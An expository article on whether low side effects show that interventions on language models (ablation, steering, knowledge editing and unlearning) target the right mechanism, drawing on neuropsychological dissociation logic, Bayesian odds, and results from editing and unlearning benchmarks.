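# Side effects as a test of whether an intervention on a neural network targets the right mechanism

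## What side effects are supposed to show

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Training produces its inner workings by adjusting billions of numbers, so researchers have to find out afterwards which numbers do what. One common way is an intervention, in which a researcher deliberately changes something inside the network and observes how the output changes. If a model stops refusing requests after a researcher switches off a few of its parts, those parts look like the source of the refusals.

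Interventions rarely change only one thing. An intervention that stops a model from refusing requests may also make it worse at French. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. When an intervention works without them, many researchers take this as evidence that it targeted the parts of the network that actually produce the behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on facts about neural networks that are easy to take for granted.

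### Transformers and four ways to intervene on them

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

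Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so the residual stream at "she" can pick up who "she" refers to. MLP layers work on each token separately. According to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), the query and key matrices together shape which positions a head attends to, while the value and output matrices shape what it takes from those positions and writes to the residual stream.

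Those matrices consist of weights, numbers that the model learns during training and that stay the same for every input. Activations, such as the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from a particular text.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, researchers zeroed the outputs of chosen attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, and the model retold Cinderella in fragments. Steering leaves every component in place and changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector. The same researchers averaged the activations of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, over transcripts of people with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which speech stays fluent but loses its sense. They subtracted the average for healthy speakers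 and added the difference to the model's activations as it told the story. The resulting story was fluent and irrelevant.

The other two kinds of intervention change weights. Model editing makes the model output a new fact in place of an old one, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome rather than Paris. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities from the model, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. It requires a forget set, the examples to erase, and a retain set, the examples to leave alone.

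### The inference and its best case

To explain a model's refusals, a researcher has to make a claim about their mechanism, the internal parts and steps that produce them. A claim about which parts are involved is called a localization. An intervention is faithful if it produces its effect by changing the mechanism the researcher says it changes. Someone who only wants fewer refusals may not care how the intervention works.

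An intervention on the right mechanism should change the target behaviour and little else, so damage elsewhere suggests that the researcher picked the wrong site or one that is too broad. Some other changes are entailed by the intended one and don't count against the intervention. For example, if an edit has really changed the model's location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy. Side effects are the changes that remain after excluding the target effect and the entailed changes.

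The strongest argument for checking side effects is that selective damage is unlikely to be a coincidence. A language model uses the same set of weights to translate, do arithmetic, write code and recall historical facts. If someone damages weights unrelated to arithmetic, there is no reason to expect only arithmetic to get worse. So if arithmetic fails and everything else still works, the natural explanation is that the damaged parts did arithmetic and nothing else. If translation and code fail too, the intervention probably broke something that all three need, and the failure at arithmetic reveals little about how the model adds.

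All of this requires mechanisms that can be disrupted separately. You can identify the kitchen's circuit by switching off one fuse only if the kitchen has its own circuit. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), sets out the corresponding assumptions for research on brain injuries: the mind consists of somewhat independent components (modularity), damage can remove components but not add new ones (subtractivity), and healthy people all share the same components (universality). Without universality, researchers could not combine findings from different patients.

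Language models meet the last two assumptions better than brains do. A network with fixed weights does not heal or relearn after an ablation. A researcher can damage as many identical copies of it as needed and can measure exactly how the intact network performed. But as Roll and colleagues point out, an ablation can put the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, so the remaining parts may behave abnormally for reasons that have little to do with what the missing part normally does. Neither the architecture nor the training of a transformer guarantees the remaining assumption, modularity.

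### Lessons from injured brains

Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about patients, and they learned to distrust the simplest version of the argument. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber considered injuries to the temporal lobes, which impair visual discrimination. Davies separates two questions about such a case. The first is whether the temporal lobes are involved in visual discrimination while other areas are not. The second is whether the temporal lobes are dedicated to it or have other functions too. Researchers who measure side effects in a language model are gathering evidence on the second question. But they usually want to know where the mechanism is, and a site can contain the mechanism for computing sums while also serving many other functions.

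If the temporal injury spares discrimination by touch, the result is a single dissociation, meaning that damage impairs one task and leaves another intact. Teuber worried that touch might also rely on the temporal lobes but be less easily impaired by damage. Davies takes a plainer example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can still read common words but not rare ones. The patient's whole reading system has weakened, which affects rare words first because they are harder to read, and no separate module for rare words has been lost.

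Teuber wanted a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task II but manages task I, and a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, shows the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain both results, since both patients ought to fail whichever task is harder.

The classic pair of cases comes from the study of memory. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was fine, at six digits forward and five backward. This fitted the 1960s theory that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, since HM could have lost only the last stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described KF, who after a severe head injury could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material for the long term at a normal rate.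 Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, on first hearing of the case, that it was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases pushed the field towards a model with two routes.

Some human abilities do seem to separate this cleanly in the brain. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (2017) reports on another patient, JB, and concludes that the logic of subtraction works for short-term memory of speech sounds. It leaves open whether that logic works for meaning or for executive functions.

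A typical side-effect test on a language model shows only a single dissociation. The researcher ablates some attention heads, finds that the target behaviour disappears while benchmark scores hold up, and does not look for a second site with the opposite pattern. Shallice's objection then applies, because the target may just have been the most fragile of the behaviours tested. Small artificial networks show that this can happen. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), trained networks on a mixture of regular and irregular items and then removed connections at random. Regular items outlasted irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent items outlasted rare ones of the same kind, although no part of the network specialized in either. The items that the network learned first survived the longest. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a similarly one-sided result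 from ablating single units in a network that repeats words.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. David Plaut built a reading network in which every connection took part in reading both abstract and concrete words. As Davies recounts, removing 20% of its feedforward connections mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of its recurrent connections mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. The two sets of connections did different work, but neither was a module for one kind of word. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with only one route and one mechanism. They attributed these results to the extremes expected in a normal distribution.

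Bullinaria objects that very small networks produce double dissociations too easily, because single units have so much influence that they act as modules. In larger, distributed networks, the double dissociations between regular and irregular items disappeared and only single ones remained. If that carries over to language models, which are much larger still, we should give some weight to a double dissociation in one of them and little to a single dissociation. But a transformer is very different from a network with a hundred hidden units, and Bullinaria's results don't prove that the pattern carries over.

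### Lesioned language models

Recent work on language models borrows both the reasoning and the vocabulary of neuropsychology. Researchers call ablations "lesions", and they choose which units to ablate with "localizers", which compare activations on two sets of stimuli, as in brain imaging. Some early studies did not check for side effects. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to studies that claimed to have found a language network because zeroing it harmed language, without showing that the harm was limited to language. The units might have supported the model's abilities in general.

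*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) handles this better by predicting both which abilities an ablation should impair and which it should leave intact. The researchers located units in 20 models that seemed to support theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They predicted that ablating those units would lower scores on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about implied meaning, but not on basic linguistic benchmarks. They also ablated the least active units for comparison.

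A more common comparison is the random-site control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen parts of the same size. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this control on OLMo, a dense transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through eight of them. The team ranked units by their importance for imitating patients with Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia, knocked out up to 2% of them, and gave the models a text version of a standard clinical test. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random ones did. The Broca and Wernicke lesions soon had similar effects on the dense model's score, but their effects stayed further apart in the mixture-of-experts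 model, so how well mechanisms separate may depend on the architecture.

The comparison with random lesions shows that the chosen units matter more than average, but not that they matter for one thing in particular, because the score measures only overall severity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights in a "core" that mattered for several languages. The model's activations then became much worse at predicting brain scans of people listening to a story. But the same lesion raised one model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that damaged has lost nearly all its abilities, including brain prediction. The researchers concede that their random control does not settle whether the core matters for brain prediction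 in particular. They propose varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that do equal damage to language modelling overall.

Their language-specific lesions are more informative. Removing weights important for English, Chinese or French mostly hurt predictions for native speakers of the matching language, which comes close to a double dissociation. It is unclear how far to trust such a pattern. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar test in 17 models. Ablating "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17, but ablating "English" neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry disappeared when the researchers ranked neurons by a different measure of importance, with each effect reaching significance in seven of nine models.

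Controls have also refuted some localizations. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for theory-of-mind units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and for mathematics units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the top 1% of units in 16 models. This did no more damage than zeroing random units or the least active ones, and zeroing the mathematics units impaired theory of mind more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), lesioning the localized units reproduced the patients' overall error patterns, which would have looked like a successful localization if random sets of units had not reproduced them equally well.

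### Two claims and the odds

The claim that high side effects mean a wrong site is different from the claim that low side effects mean a right site, though people often confuse them. Both assume that right sites have low side effects. If so, high side effects count against a site, but low ones alone don't show that a site is right, since wrong sites might have low side effects too. The first claim therefore fails if intervening at right sites often does damage, and the second fails if intervening at wrong sites often does none.

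Bayes' theorem makes the difference exact. Davies uses its odds form to weigh double dissociations, and it fits side effects just as well:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(low side effects | right site) / P(low side effects | wrong site)

The prior odds are the probability that the site was right divided by the probability that it was wrong, before anyone measured side effects. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is all that the measurement adds. Both probabilities in the ratio refer to interventions that achieved their target effect, because an intervention too weak to do anything would not affect other abilities either.

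Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of interventions at right sites have low side effects, and 50% of those at wrong sites do. The ratio is 1.2. A researcher who started with a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to about 23% after seeing low side effects, a gain that hardly justifies the computing time. If only 5% of interventions at wrong sites had low side effects, the ratio would be 12, and the same researcher would move from 20% to 75%. The difference comes entirely from the rate at wrong sites, which a study of a single site does not measure.

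When side effects are high, the ratio uses the percentages subtracted from 100%, so 60% and 50% become 40% and 50%. The table adds a third invented case.

| Low side effects at right sites | Low side effects at wrong sites | Low side effects multiply the odds by | High side effects multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

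In the second row, a clean result is strong evidence that the intervention targets the right mechanism, while a messy one cuts the odds of that by slightly more than half. In the third row, a messy result nearly rules that out, and a clean one is only weak evidence for it. Someone could reasonably accept either claim and reject the other.

How often a well-placed intervention causes side effects depends largely on entanglement, meaning how much the target shares parts with other abilities. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found significant overlap between the sets of heads whose removal produced different types of aphasia. A misplaced intervention is more likely to cause no side effects if it can block a behaviour selectively without touching its mechanism, or if the network has many parts it can do without. Earlier studies cited in the same paper found that most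 attention heads can be removed with little loss, and when Roll and colleagues ablated single layers in a model of seven billion weights, they detected no symptoms. An intervention site that is far too broad could therefore include many idle parts without producing visible side effects.

A double dissociation is evidence for two routes only if it is more likely in a network with two routes than in a network with one. Plunkett and Bandelow damaged 13,720 copies of a single-route network at random. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. From this, Davies calculates that the chance of a double dissociation in such a network is about 1.3 in a million. This figure alone doesn't support two routes, because the chance in a two-route network might be tiny as well. Davies suggests building a two-route network, damaging it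 in the same way and counting the dissociations. The equivalent for side effects is to intervene on networks in which the location of the mechanism is already known.

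## Deciding in advance which changes should follow

Changes that follow logically from the intended one don't count against an intervention, but their absence does. If an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the model still says the tower is in France, the edit has probably changed little more than how the model completes one sentence. A count of changed answers outside the target would give this edit a perfect score and penalize an edit that also changed the country to Italy.

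A researcher therefore needs to list the entailed changes before intervening, because almost any result can be explained afterwards. For example, ablating some attention heads might stop a model from adding numbers and also make it worse at telling the time. Someone who believes the heads do arithmetic could reply that telling the time requires addition. If the model could still tell the time, the same person could cite that as proof that the damage was selective. Because this person would count either outcome for telling the time as support, neither outcome is evidence that the heads do arithmetic.

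Model editing is the best place to learn how to write such a list, since the consequences of a fact are often easy to work out.

### One edit and six kinds of test

Editing researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris). An edit replaces the object or adds another one. The standard benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact, checked that the edited model gave the new object in answer to the original question and its paraphrases, and that unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) objected in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that these checks leave out everything that follows from the new fact, and they built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test those consequences.

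One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edit leads to six kinds of question:

| Kind of test | Question after the edit | Correct answer | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, since the relation runs both ways | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Yes |
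| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, since Prince founded the label | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | Yes |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | No |

The team generated its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using handwritten rules and templates for 54 relations. The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact.

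Cohen and colleagues tested three editors. ROME makes a small, calculated change to the weights of an MLP layer, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a local edit. For comparison, they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had known the original facts.

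The editors averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and subset. They did well on aliases, with at least 86.8% in every setting, and much worse on most other tests. These are the averages for GPT-2:

| Kind of test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
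| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The bottom row covers neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. The editing methods disturbed most of these too, so narrow edits don't explain the missed consequences. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In the rest it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", a wrong object or unrelated text.

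Putting the fact in the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. LLaMA often gave the right consequences of a fact when the fact was in its prompt, so poor reasoning can't explain every consequence that was missing after a ROME edit.

RippleEdits doesn't test distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer for the population of Poland. Its quality check of 200 questions covered grammar and whether the entity types matched, but not whether each answer follows from the edit.

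### Whether newer editors do better

Newer editors are better at leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged. AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions that should not affect a set of preserved knowledge. An appendix to *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a similar editor, reports results for 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on both aliases and preservation, compared with 13% and 7% for MEMIT. But it scored only 21% on logical generalization and 0% on Compositionality II, where SUIT also scored 0%. A test of side effects alone would not reveal these failures.

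Some of the apparent progress on consequences also comes from easy questions. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that 31.9% of the propagation questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying. A small Llama model with all its weights trained on the new fact scored 76.0% on those questions and 7.8% on the others, where the unedited model scored 9.2%.

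Their own editor, PropMEND, trains MEND's second network on the consequences themselves. It scored 22.4% on the questions that a model can't answer by copying, against 12.7% for MEMIT, and matched the result of putting the fact in the prompt. But it generalized poorly. On a second dataset, PropMEND scored 64.0% when the entities and relations were familiar from its training and 17.7% when both were unfamiliar. With a larger network and more training data, the score rose to 98.5% on the familiar cases but only to 17.8% on the unfamiliar ones.

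*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores. On LLaMA3, its editor reached 72.1% on logical generalization, against 60.5% for AlphaEdit. But every method in that comparison received related facts along with the main one, including consequences to install and neighbours to preserve. The scores therefore show how well an editor can make entailed changes that someone has already listed, and give little evidence about whether editing one fact alone also changes the facts that follow from it.

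A different approach is to train the model on many documents in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents to implant a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer implied. After this training, the model's answers often fit the implanted fact, except when the fact was absurd, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The model also brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions unless the team tagged the documents and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

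Putting the edited fact in the prompt remains a strong baseline. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compares several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits. Retrieving the fact and placing it in the prompt scored 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen2.5-7B, while AlphaEdit scored 0.14 and 0.17. ROME scored 0.15 on Qwen, about the same as no edit. Small differences mean little with only 100 edits, but the prompt's lead over AlphaEdit and ROME is large.

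Singh also points out that one setting in a common editing toolkit restores the original weights before returning the model, so the researcher unknowingly tests an unedited model and finds no side effects. Checking a list of entailed changes reveals the mistake immediately, because none of them will have occurred.

### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Cohen and colleagues used "ripple effect" for the changes that an edit implies and that the model should make, but others use the term for unwanted changes. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) is mainly about unwanted side effects, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) defines ripple effects as unintended changes while citing Cohen and colleagues for the term. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) also mean unintended changes, and they point out that this differs from Cohen and colleagues'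 usage.

Small ripple effects count as a strength of an editor in some papers and a weakness in others. Huang and colleagues separate "positive" from "negative" ripple effects. Averaged over five editors on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. A single ripple score would hide that these editors failed in both directions. It is therefore important to check whether a high ripple score is good before using it.

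### Deleting a fact that other facts support

When researchers edit a fact, they work out what follows from the new one, but when they delete a fact, they look for other facts from which the model could infer it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that no longer retains the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but does retain the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a deletion superficial if the deleted fact still follows from the facts that remain, and deep if it doesn't.

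In deep unlearning, the list of entailed changes can't always specify which facts should disappear. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter books from two other facts, that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father. Unlearning that they are siblings requires removing at least one of these facts, but logic doesn't determine which. The entailed change is therefore that at least one fact on each supporting path disappears.

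*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) turned this into a method called DUMIC. It first searches for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object, using both the model's answers and names decoded from its intermediate activations. It then discards chains that don't support the target and facts that the model doesn't confidently know. Finally, it weights each remaining fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. In graph theory, this set is called a minimum cut.

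Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's confidence is 95% that Arthur is Ron's father, 80% that he is Ginny's father, 90% that Molly is Ron's mother, and 85% that she is Ginny's mother. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 3.50. The minimum cut removes only 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, by deleting the two facts about Ginny's parents and keeping the two about Ron's.

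The team extracted 4,122 facts from the seven novels and chose 100 targets for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. The targets were the known facts with the most supporting paths, so the results probably overstate how hard it is to delete an ordinary fact. The team compared deleting the targets alone, the targets with all the supporting facts the search found, and the targets with the minimum cut.

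Two of the measures need explaining. The recovery score measures how far unlearning has broken the supporting paths. A path is only as strong as the fact on it in which the model has the least confidence. If the model now gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown", the path scores 1. Otherwise its score is

1 − (path confidence after unlearning / path confidence before).

The locality score is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stays the same. For each target, the team sampled 30 facts within three steps of it, leaving out the target and its supporting facts.

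These are the results for an unlearning method that makes the forget set less likely while training on a retain set:

| Model | Facts deleted | Recovery paths broken | Locality | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |
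| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |

Deleting all the supporting facts broke nearly every path in Gemma but lowered locality from 0.926 to 0.196. With the minimum cut, locality was 0.844, but many more paths remained usable. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where most of the extra forgetting remained with a small loss of locality.

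Part of the damage might come from deleting more examples, since the minimum cut raised the forget set for Qwen from 100 examples to 236. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarged the targets-only set to 236. With all five unlearning methods they tried, the minimum cut still broke more paths and had lower locality. With the method in the table, the minimum cut had a recovery score of 0.883 and locality of 0.891, compared with 0.716 and 0.924 for the enlarged targets-only set.

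A more thorough intervention can therefore do more damage than a shallow one. Ranking these deletions by side effects alone would usually favor the version that left the model best able to rebuild the fact. One exception came with plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set. The minimum cut gave Gemma slightly higher locality than deleting the targets alone (0.905 against 0.888), though that run also used one pass of training instead of two.

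The recovery score can also mislead. When gradient ascent deleted all the supporting facts from Gemma, the score was a perfect 1.000, but locality and reasoning both fell to zero. This can happen because a model that gets every question wrong is counted as having every path broken. The score also measures confidence in the supporting facts, not whether the model can work out the target from them. The locality test has a different problem. It excludes only each target's own supporting facts, so it may count a fact deleted on purpose for one target as damage near another.

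### A template, and what to do with doubtful cases

Before the intervention, put every planned test question into one of four groups:

| Group | What belongs in it | Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome | Deleting that Ron and Ginny are siblings | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | The behaviour to change, however someone phrases the question | The tower's city | Whether they are siblings | No change means the intervention failed |
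| Entailed change | What must also change if the target really has | The tower's country | At least one fact on each supporting path | No change counts against the intervention |
| Side effect | What should stay the same | The city of the Louvre | Who teaches at Hogwarts | Any change counts as damage |
| Doubtful | What informed people could reasonably dispute | Whether the tower was built for a fair in Paris | Whether Ron has a sister | Report separately |

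The same groups work for ablation and steering, but there the entailed changes follow from a theory of the mechanism rather than from logic. If certain heads are supposed to add numbers, ablating them should also harm addition in word problems. Writing the reason next to each prediction lets others dispute it. It is best to leave out consequences that the model could get right by copying from the edit.

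It also helps to check that the unedited model can draw each inference when the new fact is in its prompt. If it can't, a missing consequence after the edit is weak evidence against the intervention. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edited model's failure to draw an inference might come from the editing method or from the model never having had consistent beliefs.

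The doubtful group will often be larger than expected. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude on learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The Prince example has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues treat his mother as a fact that should stay the same, but elsewhere they describe a rule that siblings share a mother. Under that rule, making Carminowe his sibling could change Prince's mother or Carminowe's.

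Researchers can resolve some doubtful cases by specifying the new fact in more detail. Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs about the world in which the fact is true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description can state whether the length of a year changes. Other consequences are only more or less likely. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much. In such cases it is safer to predict only the direction of the change, or to make no prediction. Hase and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities. After editing, the model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

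Researchers can calculate the result twice, once counting all the remaining cases as entailed changes and once counting them all as facts that should have stayed the same. If this choice changes which of two interventions looks better, the test has not shown which one is better.

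## Measuring damage near the target and far from it

No one can test everything a language model should still be able to do after an intervention, so every measurement of side effects covers only a sample. The choice of sample matters because damage is usually uneven. Unlearning how to culture a virus may hurt a model's knowledge of vaccines and leave its knowledge of French history intact. The model would then show almost no damage on a test made up mostly of history questions.

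### Broad benchmarks

The usual check is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. A large drop on MMLU is good evidence that an intervention has damaged the model broadly. A small drop is harder to interpret, because an average over many subjects hides damage to a few. If 2% of the questions concern viruses and accuracy on those falls by 30 points, the overall score falls by only 0.6 points.

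MMLU also only requires the model to pick an answer, so it can miss damage to the model's writing. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Llama3-8B-Instruct. One of them, TAR, lowered the MMLU score from 64% to 54%, but it lowered the score on MT-Bench, which rates long written answers, from 0.78 to 0.12. The team found that the model often struggled with basic fluency.

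Fluent output doesn't prove that an ability has survived. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes attempts to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl. When the edit covered a single layer, the model gradually lost the ability to write working programs. The failed programs were still recognizable as Perl, so finding this kind of damage requires running the code.

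Even an unchanged score can hide many changed answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing a model turned right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones in similar numbers. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

change in score = V × (2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number whose answers switched between right and wrong, and f is the share of those that went from wrong to right. If 100 of 1,000 answers switch and half of them go from wrong to right, the score doesn't change.

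### Perplexity and KL divergence

Researchers can measure perplexity on any text because it doesn't require a set of test questions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Many editing papers report perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), for example, ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, but LLaMA-3.2's only from 9.46 to 9.59.

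Tests on general text can miss severe damage near the target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on the forget set. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B had the same perplexity on WikiText as before. But its perplexity rose about a hundredfold on text that it was not meant to forget from the same fields as the forget set.

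It is also hard to say what a given rise in perplexity costs. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget small sets of Wikipedia passages, then wrote multiple-choice questions about passages at three distances:

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
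| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The two measures put the passages in the same order, but perplexity on other topics more than doubled while accuracy fell by less than three points.

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the intervention:

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

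T is the number of positions in the text, and pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the probabilities of token v at position t before and after the intervention. KL is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. In an invented example, a model gives "Paris" 80%, "Lyon" 15% and everything else 5%. An edit changes these to 60%, 35% and 5%. "Paris" is still the top answer, so accuracy stays the same, but KL is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.15 × log(0.15/0.35), or about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

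This sensitivity makes KL useful for finding damage that has not yet changed any answers, but a KL of 0.10 has no fixed meaning. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.20 in the Paris example), was close to that share almost everywhere. Felicio didn't test edits or steering, so the conversion may not apply to them. KL values are safest to compare when they come from the same model on the same text.

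Small KL values are also prone to numerical error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a model with two nearly identical 8-bit versions of it. A standard software function understated the average KL by 19.0% for one and 4.4% for the other, and returned impossible negative values for many tokens. Researchers should check for negative values before reporting that an intervention changed almost nothing.

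KL counts every change as damage, including entailed changes and improvements. When the aim is to forget particular training examples, a model retrained without them is a better reference. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses this reference for image classifiers and counts only the losses that retraining would have avoided. Retraining a large language model usually costs too much, so researchers have to remove the entailed changes by hand, using the list they made earlier.

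### How the CounterFact score hid failures

Ordinary text rarely mentions facts close to an edit, so editing researchers test those separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model, with "neighbourhood prompts" for each. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, these prompts test the locations of other things in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts for which the edited model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

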